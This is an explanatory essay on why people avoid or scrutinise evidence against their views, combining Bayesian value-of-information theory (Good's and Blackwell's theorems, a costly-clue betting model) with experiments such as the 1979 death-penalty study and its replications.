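# Why people avoid or scrutinise evidence against their views: models of information choice and persuasion

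## The puzzle, and when information is worth having

People often avoid evidence against their views, or scrutinise it more closely than evidence in their favour. Suppose two readers both think that rent control does more harm than good, and their newspaper runs an article defending it. One sees the headline and turns the page. The other reads the article twice, looking for mistakes, though she would have read it once, quickly, if it had agreed with her. Psychologists have often traced both habits to motivated reasoning, in which a person's thinking is steered partly by the conclusion they want. Economists and decision theorists have asked whether someone who reasons correctly from the evidence and wants only to decide well could have either habit.

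People avoid valid information, sometimes even when it is free. This is puzzling on the standard economic view, which Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) describe in *Information Avoidance*. On that view, information is valuable only so far as it leads to better decisions, so nobody should go out of their way to avoid it unless ignorance gives them some strategic advantage.

### Exposure, scrutiny and assimilation

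Selective exposure means choosing sources expected to agree with one's view, or avoiding those expected to disagree, as the reader who turned the page did. To measure it, psychologists usually ask participants to state an attitude or make a decision, then count what they pick from a list of titles or abstracts, typically half on their side and half against. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development and could then choose to hear a speech for either position. They overwhelmingly chose the speech they already agreed with.

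Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled decades of such studies and found a moderate preference, of 0.36 standard deviations, for information that agreed with people's views. The preference reversed when opposing information helped with a task. For instance, people who expect to debate an issue want to know what the other side will argue. This reversal fits the economic view well.

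Some experiments test whether people will forgo money to avoid opposing arguments. *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* reports an experiment in which people said whether Spain should do more for refugees from North Africa, then chose between two lotteries. They could read and answer questions on eight arguments against their own position for a chance to win 10 euros, or on eight arguments they agreed with for a chance to win 7. Anyone who chose the second lottery accepted a smaller prize to read agreeable arguments, but that choice alone does not show why. They may have found opposing arguments more tiring to read, or been sure that nothing in them would change their mind.

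Evidence is congruent if, at face value, it supports what a person already believes, and incongruent if it opposes it. Selective scrutiny means examining incongruent evidence longer or more critically, as the woman who read the article twice did. Biased assimilation means concluding that mixed evidence, on balance, supports the view one already held. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both did this.

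These behaviours can occur separately. A reader may go through an opposing study line by line and end up persuaded by it, while another gives two conflicting studies equal time and comes away surer than before. But the behaviours are not always easy to tell apart. Golman and colleagues point out that glancing at a headline and skipping the article can be classified as either avoiding the information or failing to attend to it.

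### Bayes' rule and the martingale property

Whether any of this is a mistake depends on a standard of correct reasoning, and the usual standard is Bayesian. A person holds a prior, the probability she gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and moves to a posterior, the probability she gives it afterwards. Any evidence counts as a signal if its chance of appearing depends on what is true. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

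posterior = (prior × chance of the signal if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the signal)

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a new bus lane has shortened journeys. The council is about to publish a report, and she thinks such reports are right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the lane works. The report will be favourable if the lane works and the report is right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), or if the lane does not work and the report is wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). The overall chance of a favourable report is therefore 0.56, and after reading one she should believe the claim with probability 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. An unfavourable report has a chance of 0.44 and should lower her probability to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.27.

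The average of the resident's two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 ≈ 0.6, which equals her prior. This is an example of the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. The resident knows that her belief will change and that it is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so her expected change is zero.

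Given this property, a Bayesian who trusts her own later reasoning cannot justify skipping the article by saying it would only push her towards the wrong view. If she expects the article to make her more favourable to rent control, she should already be more favourable to it.

People do seem to make such predictions. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) recalls having Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century* and Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* on the same shelf, and knowing which would make him gloomier about the economic system. He does not conclude that readers like him are irrational, because standard Bayesian models leave no room for evidence that is hard to interpret, and he thinks much evidence is. He gives the example of a word puzzle with missing letters. Someone who finds a solution becomes certain that one exists, while someone who finds none cannot tell whether the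 puzzle is impossible or she has missed something, and should stay near 50 per cent. The average of a large rise and a small fall is a rise, so the direction of the average change is predictable. If Dorst is right, the martingale property holds for signals that a person knows how to interpret, and may fail for others.

### What a clue is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a signal raises the expected payoff of the decision it informs, before subtracting the signal's cost. The simplest decision to work with is a bet that pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

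Let *q* be the bettor's probability that the claim is true. With nothing more to go on she backs the likelier side, and her expected payoff is max(*q*, 1 − *q*), the larger of the two numbers. Now offer her a clue that is right with probability *a*, where *a* is at least one half. She can ignore it, which leaves her where she was, or she can bet whichever way it points. If she follows it she wins exactly when the clue is right. That happens with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)*a*, which is just *a*; her own belief has dropped out. She will follow the clue only if doing so beats ignoring it, so the clue is worth

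*a* − max(*q*, 1 − *q*), or zero if that is negative.

For the resident with *q* = 0.6 and a report of accuracy 0.8, the value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For a neighbour who is already 90 per cent sure, the difference is 0.8 − 0.9, which is negative, so the report is worth nothing to him. The table shows how the value falls to zero as confidence grows.

| Prior belief in the claim | Payoff without the clue | Belief after an unfavourable clue | Payoff with the clue | Value of the clue |
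|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the middle column, an unfavourable report would take the neighbour from 0.9 to 0.69, a big change of opinion, but he would place the same bet because 0.69 is still above one half. Evidence can therefore be highly informative and still be worthless for the choice at hand. Vaccari (2024) gives a political example in *Belief patterns with information processing*. Staunch supporters of a party have little reason to study the other side's platform because they have already settled their vote, while undecided voters have a good deal to gain from it.

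This only partly explains the page-turner. The formula includes just the accuracy of the clue and the strength of the belief. Until the neighbour opens the report, it is neither congruent nor incongruent with his belief, and an equally accurate clue from a source he likes would also be worth nothing to him. So the formula can explain why confident people read little, but not yet why people read only one side.

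It is also hard to reconcile with Hart and colleagues' finding that the preference for agreeable information was weaker among people who were confident in their view. In the betting problem, unsure people have the most to gain from a clue of any kind, so it is hard to see why they should lean most towards friendly sources.

### Good's theorem

In the bet, the clue's value is never negative, because the bettor can always ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the same holds for decisions in general. If a person makes a free observation before choosing, her expected payoff is at least as high as if she chose at once, and it is strictly higher if the observation might change her choice.

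Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer and retold in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). A racehorse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more. Ayer asked why, if both calculations are correct, we should bet using the second. Good replied that acting on more evidence gives a better expected result. Others had found versions of the argument before him, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note of the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954.

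The proof is short, and the example of the resident's bet shows every step. Each cell below gives the chance that a report of that kind appears and the bet wins.

| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that the lane works | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Bet that it does not | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

If the resident bets without reading, she has to pick one row for both columns, and the better row gives 0.60. If she reads first, she can pick the better cell in each column, 0.48 and 0.32, for a total of 0.80. Reading first can never give less than the best row, because she could still pick that row in every column. For the neighbour at 0.9, the top row holds 0.72 and 0.18 and the bottom row 0.02 and 0.08. The top cell is larger in both columns, so he gets 0.90 whether or not he reads.

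Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the choice to tax policy. A government that can set a different regime in each state cannot do worse than with one regime for the whole country, because it could always choose the same one everywhere. They also caution that the theorem concerns expectations. With probability 0.12, the lane works but the report wrongly indicates that it doesn't, and the resident loses a bet she would have won had she not read the report.

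In the early 1950s, before Good compared having a signal with having none, David Blackwell had compared signals with each other. One signal is a garbling of another if it amounts to the other with noise added. Suppose a careless printer reverses the conclusion of one council report in six, at random. The accuracy of the reports falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and their value to the resident from 0.2 to 0.1. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Blackwell's result that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her prior and the stakes, weakly prefers the other. Good's theorem is the special case in which the garbled signal is pure noise.

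A better signal also spreads the possible posteriors further apart around the same average, which links Blackwell's ranking to the martingale property. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes this spread among the equivalent conditions. The clean report moves the resident's belief to 0.27 or 0.86, while the misprinted one moves it only to 0.39 or 0.78, and the average is 0.6 in both cases. Blackwell's ranking is partial, however. When neither source is a noisy copy of the other, the one a person should prefer can depend on what she already believes and what she has to decide.

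### What the theorem assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands. He has a point, because the conclusion holds only under certain conditions, four of which matter here.

The information has to be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and uses up no other opportunity. Nobody is irrational for not having every accountant in town check their tax return. When getting information does require giving something up, a person should look only if the information is worth more than what they give up. For the neighbour at 0.9, the report isn't worth the two minutes it takes to read.

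Good's argument assumes a lone decision-maker, so nobody else reacts to the decision to look. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states the condition as a requirement that the observation not change the relevant facts, and illustrates it with a film in which Costello, who must keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. Other people's reactions can also violate this condition. A threat sent by letter cannot influence someone who is known not to have opened it, and opening the letter encourages the sender to carry out the threat.

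The later self, who will have the information, must share the present self's aims and use the information well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst available act. In a milder case, based on the bet, the neighbour knows that he always ends up agreeing with the last thing he read. He is 90 per cent likely to win, but if he reads the report he will follow it, and his chance will drop to 80 per cent. This drop is the −0.1 that the formula rounded up to zero, and it occurs because he cannot ignore the report once he has read it.

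*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) contains a general version of this. When whoever acts on the data follows a fixed, suboptimal rule, Blackwell's guarantee can fail, and more informative data can do harm. Strategic ignorance means declining information because it would change someone's later behaviour, including one's own, for the worse.

Using information well also requires knowing what one has learned, and Ahmed and Salow think people can fail even at this. In their example, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has sixty possible positions, and can tell where the hand is only to within one position either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. The evidence therefore favours even whenever the true position is odd, and odd whenever it is even. Someone about to bet on odd or even would do better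 not to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that this account of perception is open to dispute, but Dorst's word puzzle raises the same problem.

Finally, beliefs must matter only through the decisions they inform. Golman and colleagues collect many cases in which beliefs seem to matter in themselves, because a person enjoys thinking well of her prospects or dreads finding out that she is wrong. Evidence can then make her feel worse, even when it is free to obtain.

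Under all four assumptions, a rational person may be indifferent to free evidence but never has a reason to refuse it. To explain avoidance or one-sided scrutiny as optimal choice, we must therefore drop one of these assumptions or add a cost.

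## Experiments on how people read arguments against their views

Any such explanation has to fit how people respond when they read arguments against their views. In experiments, people reliably rate these arguments as weaker than arguments that support their views, and when researchers have timed them, they have usually taken longer over the opposing arguments. It is much less clear that people end up surer of their views, though psychologists often say that someone with a strong opinion picks holes in an opposing argument, dismisses it and comes away more certain than before.

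### The death penalty experiment

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) described in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 who held strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student then read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

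One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which design went with which result, so a real difference in quality between the designs could not explain why the two sides preferred different studies.

For each study, the students first read a card with only the result and said how far it had changed their views. Then they read about the methods, along with criticisms and replies. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8, and said again how far their views had changed.

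In 2014 Guess and Coppock repeated the same procedure online with 118 people. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (2020) reports their results alongside the original ones. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
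| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both years, each side rated the study it agreed with higher on both questions. The opponents in 1979 thought neither study was well done, but they rated the one that found deterrence much lower. This is an unusually clean replication for a 1970s experiment with 48 students, and the ratings result looks solid.

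Guess and Coppock point out, however, that a person can rate a study as poor and still shift their beliefs some way towards its conclusion.

### Time and effort

Lord and colleagues thought that people with strong opinions take agreeable evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest, but they did not time their students. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments that measured effort directly. In one, students judged another student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him, and could stop once they had made up their minds. According to an account on Decision Science News, students who liked him kept turning cards over, hoping to find something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

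In another of their experiments, students tested their saliva with a strip of paper that they believed would detect an enzyme deficiency. They also believed that people with the deficiency were more prone to pancreatic disease. The deficiency was fictitious, and the strip behaved the same way for everyone, but the experimenters had told some students that this meant good health and others that it meant they had the deficiency.

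The students had also heard that the test could take from ten seconds to two minutes. Those with the bad result waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding the test was complete, as Edwards and Smith (1996) note in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. They rated the test as less accurate, thought of more ways to explain the result away, and were more likely to test themselves again.

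According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. But surprise alone might have made the students check the bad result, since most of them presumably thought they were healthy.

Edwards and Smith looked for the same behaviour with moral and political arguments. They gave 112 students at the University of Michigan a questionnaire about their opinions. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them came to a laboratory and read 14 short arguments on a computer, one on each side of seven issues. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. One was that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks killing innocent people. Edwards and Smith asked the students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and stressed that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion.

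On five of the seven issues, students with strong views rated arguments against their position about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments, though the average argument took only about 12 seconds to read. The two exceptions were executing murderers under 16 and randomly checking drivers' blood alcohol, which were among the issues the students said they knew and cared least about.

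Afterwards the students spent three minutes on each issue writing down whatever came to mind about one of the two conclusions. When they disagreed with it, they wrote mostly objections, and on several issues they also wrote more in total. In a second experiment, 85 students at Brown University read one argument against the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty wrote 5.2 thoughts on average, and opponents wrote 3.5.

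The total number of thoughts people had differed between congruent and incongruent arguments. This counts against the simpler explanation that their thoughts are lopsided just because they know more arguments for their own side. If that were the reason, most of their thoughts would favour their view whatever they read, but they would have about as many thoughts after either kind of argument.

Opposing arguments may also take longer to read because they are less familiar, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Edwards and Smith chose simple, well-known arguments to guard against it, but they never measured how familiar each one was to each reader.

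Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found much the same with affirmative action and gun control in two studies of 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. When the students rated arguments on both sides of an issue, they thought the ones they agreed with were stronger, and they spent about four to seven seconds longer on the ones they disagreed with. When they wrote down their thoughts, they argued against the opposing arguments and mostly didn't challenge the ones that supported their views.

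In another task, the students chose which arguments to read from a grid of 16 on a screen. Each argument was hidden and labelled only with its source. For gun control, the sources were the two main political parties, the National Rifle Association and a group called Citizens Against Handguns. Each student could open eight arguments. Two of the four groups were on each side, so a student could have opened eight arguments from their own side and none from the other.

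Taber and Lodge asked the students to be even-handed, but when the students could choose what to read, they still tended to open arguments from groups they agreed with. Yet they lingered over opposing arguments when they had to read them. A simple explanation of one habit doesn't easily explain the other. If people study opposing arguments because they have more to learn from them, we would expect them to seek those arguments out. Avoiding them because they are unpleasant is also hard to square with spending longer on them than necessary.

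### Do attitudes move apart?

Polarisation means two people's beliefs moving further apart, often after they see the same evidence. The 1979 experiment is famous mostly because it seemed to show this. After reading both studies in full, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

Earlier, when the students had seen only the result of a study, both camps said they had moved in the direction of that result. Supporters, for example, reported moving 0.7 points away from the death penalty after seeing that a study had found no deterrence, but 0.7 points towards it after reading the methods and criticisms of the same study.

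All of these figures are the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed. Someone who has just written an essay criticising a study may say she has become more opposed to its conclusion when she means that she is still opposed to it.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to test how general the effect was. People again showed substantial biased assimilation when they read essays on two controversial issues, and on capital punishment they again reported that their views had moved apart. Instead of relying on people's own reports of change, several teams have asked for their attitudes before and after reading and calculated the difference. Guess and Coppock write that no replication of the 1979 experiment has found polarisation with this method.

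Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argued that researchers had been treating two kinds of change as one. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao call genuine polarisation. Others start out neutral and end up with a moderate position, which may only mean that they have worked out what they think. Genuine polarisation occurred after people read mixed evidence, but not often. The data also suggested that people's views changed simply because they thought about the topic.

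If thinking alone can change people's views, comparing their attitudes before and after reading cannot show the effect of the evidence, because they might have changed just as much without it. To measure that effect, researchers need to give different evidence to different people at random. Guess and Coppock did this with nearly 700 people, including the 118 in the replication. Some read two reports that the death penalty deters murder, some read two reports that it does not, and others read one of each or reports that supported neither conclusion.

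On average, people moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they had started on. Among liberals, each report of deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and each report against it lowered belief by 0.18. Among conservatives, each report of deterrence raised belief by 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero, and each report against it lowered belief by 0.50. If anything, each group responded more to the reports it would have liked less, but the estimates are rough because there were only 121 conservatives.

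A second experiment, with about 1,200 people, used videos about the federal minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour. A full dose of videos arguing for a higher minimum raised Democrats' preferred minimum wage by $1.51 and Republicans' by $0.80. Videos arguing against an increase lowered them by $1.38 and $1.05, respectively.

People's opinions on whether to have the death penalty barely changed, even though their beliefs about deterrence did. In a third experiment, a chart linking strict gun laws to either more or fewer deaths had little effect on most people. On one measure, people who said gun control mattered little to them seemed to become more supportive of it after seeing evidence against it. But this effect was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons made. It also appeared in an unexpected group, since defensive reasoning should be strongest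 among people who care a lot about the issue.

When evidence pushes people away from its conclusion, researchers call the effect backfire, or backlash. The best-known example comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) they reported that none backfired.

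Taber and Lodge are harder to dismiss, because they did measure attitudes before and after students read the arguments. Attitudes became stronger, especially among the students who knew most about politics and those who started with the strongest views. But all the students read arguments, so it is hard to know whether the arguments strengthened their attitudes or whether the students would have become surer just by thinking about gun control for a while.

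So polarisation is the weakest of the findings. It is not the usual response to an opposing argument, though it probably happens to some people, since a minority can move away from the argument even when the average moves towards it. Evidence does not necessarily bring people together either, because if both sides move the same distance in the same direction, they disagree as much as before.

### Distrusting a source that disagrees

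The finding about ratings is solid, but it may not be a sign of bias. If a person doesn't know how reliable a source is, a report that she has good reason to think false is evidence that the source is unreliable. Jonathan Koehler, who studied how scientists judge research, used similar reasoning in 1993 to defend their preference for studies that agree with their views. In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built the same inference into a model of the news media.

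Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.8 probability that rent control does more harm than good. She comes across a report from an institute she has never heard of, and thinks the institute is equally likely to be always right or no more accurate than a coin flip.

The institute could agree with her because it is reliable and she is right, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It could also be unreliable and agree with her by luck, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance of a congruent report is therefore 0.65, and after reading one she should think the institute reliable with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.62. The chance of an incongruent report is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.35, and after reading one her trust should fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.29.

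She therefore ends up with a much higher opinion of the institute if it agrees with her, even though she applies the same rule to both reports and has no wish to be right. The table shows what happens when three readers with different priors read a report that rent control does more harm than good.

| Prior belief in the claim | Trust in the institute after the report | Belief in the claim after the report |
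|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The reader at 0.2 now thinks less of the institute, yet he has moved a long way towards its conclusion. Guess and Coppock raised this possibility about the death penalty ratings.

Now suppose the first reader sees a second report, from another unknown institute, which concludes that rent control does more good than harm. The two reports cancel out, and her belief in the claim returns to exactly 0.8, but she now gives the institute that agreed with her a 0.53 probability of being reliable and the other only 0.13. A reader who started at 0.2 returns to 0.2, with the two probabilities reversed. If both readers rated the reports, their ratings would resemble those of the students in 1979, but their beliefs about rent control would be no further apart than when they started.

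These readers start with the same opinion of each institute, so a report shifts the odds by the same factor for both. To polarise, they would have to disagree about more than rent control. If one suspected an institute of lying, he could reasonably move away from what it said while the other moved towards it. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarisation is also consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Even a clear case of it would therefore not show that people reason badly.

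The Bayesian reply allows the reader to use her prior to judge the institute, but not to count the resulting low rating as a further reason for her view. In the example, a report against her view lowers her belief from 0.8 to 0.57. If she dismissed the report as worthless and stayed at 0.8, she would be counting her prior twice.

The prior also needs to be well founded. Edwards and Smith doubt that people always reach their opinions on subjects such as abortion by a sound process, and a reader with an unfounded prior of 0.8 will distrust good sources without good reason. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers think better of newspapers that agree with them, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant its reports towards what its readers already believe.

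The reply fits the experiments better when participants could see less for themselves. Students who had never heard of the saliva test could reasonably doubt it when it gave a surprising result. The Stanford students, too, had only a summary of each study, and their expectations about the death penalty were relevant to whether the study had been done well. The reply is less convincing for Edwards and Smith's arguments, which had no source and which students were supposed to judge only by whether the conclusion followed. A student who is sure that a conclusion is false might suspect a gap in the argument that she hasn't spotted, but a two-sentence argument leaves little room for one.

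### Why spend longer?

This kind of distrust also doesn't explain the extra time. The reader can work out that her trust should fall to 0.29 from her prior and the report's conclusion, without reading the rest of the report. The students in Ditto and Lopez's experiment had the same reason to doubt their bad results, but they waited and tested again instead of simply doubting them.

Edwards and Smith suggest that because checking an argument takes effort, it makes sense only when a flaw is likely, and a flaw is more likely when the conclusion seems false. They compare this to a scientist who spends weeks finding out what went wrong with a failed experiment but accepts a successful one without checking it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has also defended closer scrutiny of opposing studies. In the rent control example, the reader does have more uncertainty left to resolve after an incongruent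 report, which leaves her at 0.57, than after a congruent one, which takes her to 0.92.

However, some of what the students did is hard to see as checking. In their second experiment, Edwards and Smith compared people who felt strongly about the death penalty with people whose views were just as extreme but less strongly felt. They chose participants with similar scores on a knowledge test, so that the groups would differ mainly in feeling. When the argument went against their views, those who felt strongly wrote more objections. They also more often repeated the same objection in different words, even though the instructions asked for a different thought on each line.

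In the Bayesian calculation, trust depends on the prior, not on feelings. A person who cares more about an issue might still have reason to check harder, because she would mind a mistake more. But writing the same objection again doesn't uncover any new flaws.

In all of these experiments, the people who most expected an argument to be wrong were usually also those who most wanted it to be wrong. They might have spent the extra time checking whether it was sound or looking for a way to reject it, and reading times look the same in both cases. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what people want to be true without changing what they expect.

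## A bet with one free clue and one costly clue

Vaccari formalises Edwards and Smith's suggestion that effort is better spent on checking arguments that seem wrong. In his small model, people bet on an answer, and paying attention takes effort. They update by Bayes' rule and do not care which answer is true, as long as they bet on the right one.

Two people, Hanna and Leo, each bet on whether a claim is true. A right bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. Hanna's prior probability that the claim is true is 0.7, and Leo's is 0.3. Both have access to the same two clues. One is free, like a headline, and is right with probability 0.6. The other is right with probability 0.8, but reading it costs 0.1, which can stand for money, time or mental effort. They see the free clue and then decide whether to read the other.

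If the free clue supports the claim, Bayes' rule raises Hanna's belief to 0.42 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.78, and Leo's to 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.39. Their beliefs are now slightly closer together.

The paid clue is worth its accuracy minus the chance of winning without it. Hanna would bet on the claim and win with probability 0.78, so the clue is worth about 0.02 to her. Leo would bet against the claim and win with probability 0.61, so it is worth about 0.19 to him. If the clue costs 0.1, only Leo buys it.

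If the paid clue goes against the claim, Leo's belief falls to 0.14. Hanna has not read it and stays at 0.78. Their beliefs started 0.40 apart and are now 0.64 apart, although both could have seen the same evidence. If Hanna had paid too, her belief would have fallen to 0.47, she would have changed her bet, and the gap would have shrunk to 0.33.

The table shows where they end up for each combination of clues.

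| Free clue | Paid clue | Hanna's final belief | Leo's final belief | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| For | Against | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Against | For | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Against | Against | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

When the clues disagree, which happens 44 per cent of the time, Hanna and Leo both become surer of the side they started on. When the clues agree, whoever started on the side they contradict pays for the second clue, reads it and changes their mind. The model therefore produces a good deal of persuasion as well as polarisation, which is consistent with Guess and Coppock's finding that people on average moved towards the evidence they read.

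Hanna can expect to earn more by checking unevenly than by treating favourable and unfavourable free clues alike. If she never paid, she would expect to earn 0.70. If she always paid, she would win 80 per cent of her bets but spend 0.10 each time, which also comes to 0.70. By paying only when the free clue goes against her, she wins 79 per cent of the time and pays 46 per cent of the time, for an expected 0.74.

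### How confidence changes what people check

At a price of 0.1, the paid clue is worth buying only if a person's chance of winning without it is below 0.7, so her belief after the free clue must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A congruent free clue moves her belief away from this range, while an incongruent one moves it towards the middle, where another clue is most likely to change her bet. The table shows what the paid clue is worth to people who lean towards the claim with different degrees of confidence.

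| Prior | Value after a congruent free clue | Value after an incongruent free clue | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Both kinds |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.19 | Only incongruent |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.13 | Only incongruent |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.01 | Neither |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The boundaries are at about 0.61 and 0.78, and the pattern is reversed for people who lean against the claim. Although all three would be following the same rule, in an experiment someone at 0.55 would look fair-minded, someone at 0.7 defensive and someone at 0.85 closed-minded.

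The boundaries depend on the price and the stakes. If the paid clue cost less than 0.02, Hanna would check both kinds of free clue, and if it cost more than 0.19 she would check neither. Someone at 0.9 would not buy the paid clue at any price, because she would make the same bet whatever the two clues turned out to be. If a right bet paid only 0.5, the value of checking an incongruent clue would halve to just under 0.1, and Hanna would stop checking anything.

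People with moderate beliefs are not always the most eager to check, either. If the free clue were right 80 per cent of the time and the paid one 60 per cent, someone with a starting belief of 0.5 would follow the free clue and have no use for the paid one.

Taber and Lodge found two habits, and the model explains one better than the other. Their students lingered over opposing arguments, as Hanna does. But they also preferred to open arguments from groups on their own side, which nobody in the model does. Very confident people in the model avoid checking agreeable evidence as well as opposing evidence.

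Economists call the broader idea rational inattention. People cannot process all the available information, so they choose what to attend to, and they can choose well. Vaccari offers only one extra clue at a fixed cost, but in many models people choose how precise a signal to get, and signals that remove more uncertainty cost more. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), for example, bases the cost on mutual information, the amount by which a signal is expected to reduce uncertainty.

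If the paid clue's price were proportional to the uncertainty it removes, Hanna's habit would be a little more expensive. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The paid clue would remove about 0.27 bits after an incongruent free clue and 0.20 bits after a congruent one, so checking an incongruent clue would cost about a third more. That check would still be worth more than eight times as much as checking a congruent clue, so Hanna would have the same reason to favour it.

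### When sensible choices look like bias

Vaccari proves that the example is typical. Unless a person starts with a belief of exactly one half or is too confident for the paid clue to matter, she is willing to pay more to check an incongruent clue than a congruent one. This difference shows in her behaviour only if the price falls between the two amounts.

Polarisation also requires that one person pays and the other does not, that the paid clue is the more accurate of the two, and that the clues disagree. Vaccari shows that polarisation never happens more than half the time, because two clues that are each right more often than not will usually agree.

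Hanna can also appear to have a confirmation bias. When the free clue supports the claim and the costly one contradicts it, the two together should lower her belief from 0.70 to 0.47, but it rises to 0.78. When both clues support the claim, she seems to under-react, stopping at 0.78 when the full evidence should take her to 0.93. An observer who assumed that she had taken in both clues would conclude that she was distorting the evidence. In Vaccari's view, the mistake would be the observer's, for ignoring the cost of attention, which can keep people from absorbing information they have access to.

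This is a fair warning about surveys and news audiences, where researchers often know what people could have read but not how closely they read it. It is less convincing about the death penalty experiment, because those students had both studies in front of them and answered questions about each. It is hard to believe that they had not read the evidence they rated as weak, though some may have skimmed it.

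Halpern and Pass (2011) had sketched a similar explanation earlier, in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*. They assume that every piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, so people read until they are sure enough and then stop. For example, the early evidence in a trial might suggest that the defendant is innocent, and the later evidence might suggest, more strongly, that he is guilty. Someone who already leaned towards innocence may stop before reaching the later evidence, while someone who leaned towards guilt keeps going. They can end up on opposite sides even though their initial beliefs differed only slightly.

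### Misreading the evidence

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, attribute the same behaviour to a mistake. In their model, a person starts undecided and receives a long series of clues, each with the same probability of being right. Once she leans one way, there is some chance that she will misread each clue that contradicts her view as one that supports it. She never misreads clues that support her view. She doesn't know she makes this mistake, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she has seen.

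Suppose each clue is right 75 per cent of the time, and she misreads half of the clues that contradict her current view as supporting it. If she leans towards the wrong answer, a quarter of the clues support it. She also misreads half of the remaining three quarters, so 62.5 per cent of the clues seem to support her. More evidence then tends to make her surer of something false. Rabin and Schrag calculate that she has about a 13 per cent chance of becoming virtually certain of the wrong answer, however many clues she receives. If she misread no more than a third of the contradicting clues, she would always find the truth eventually.

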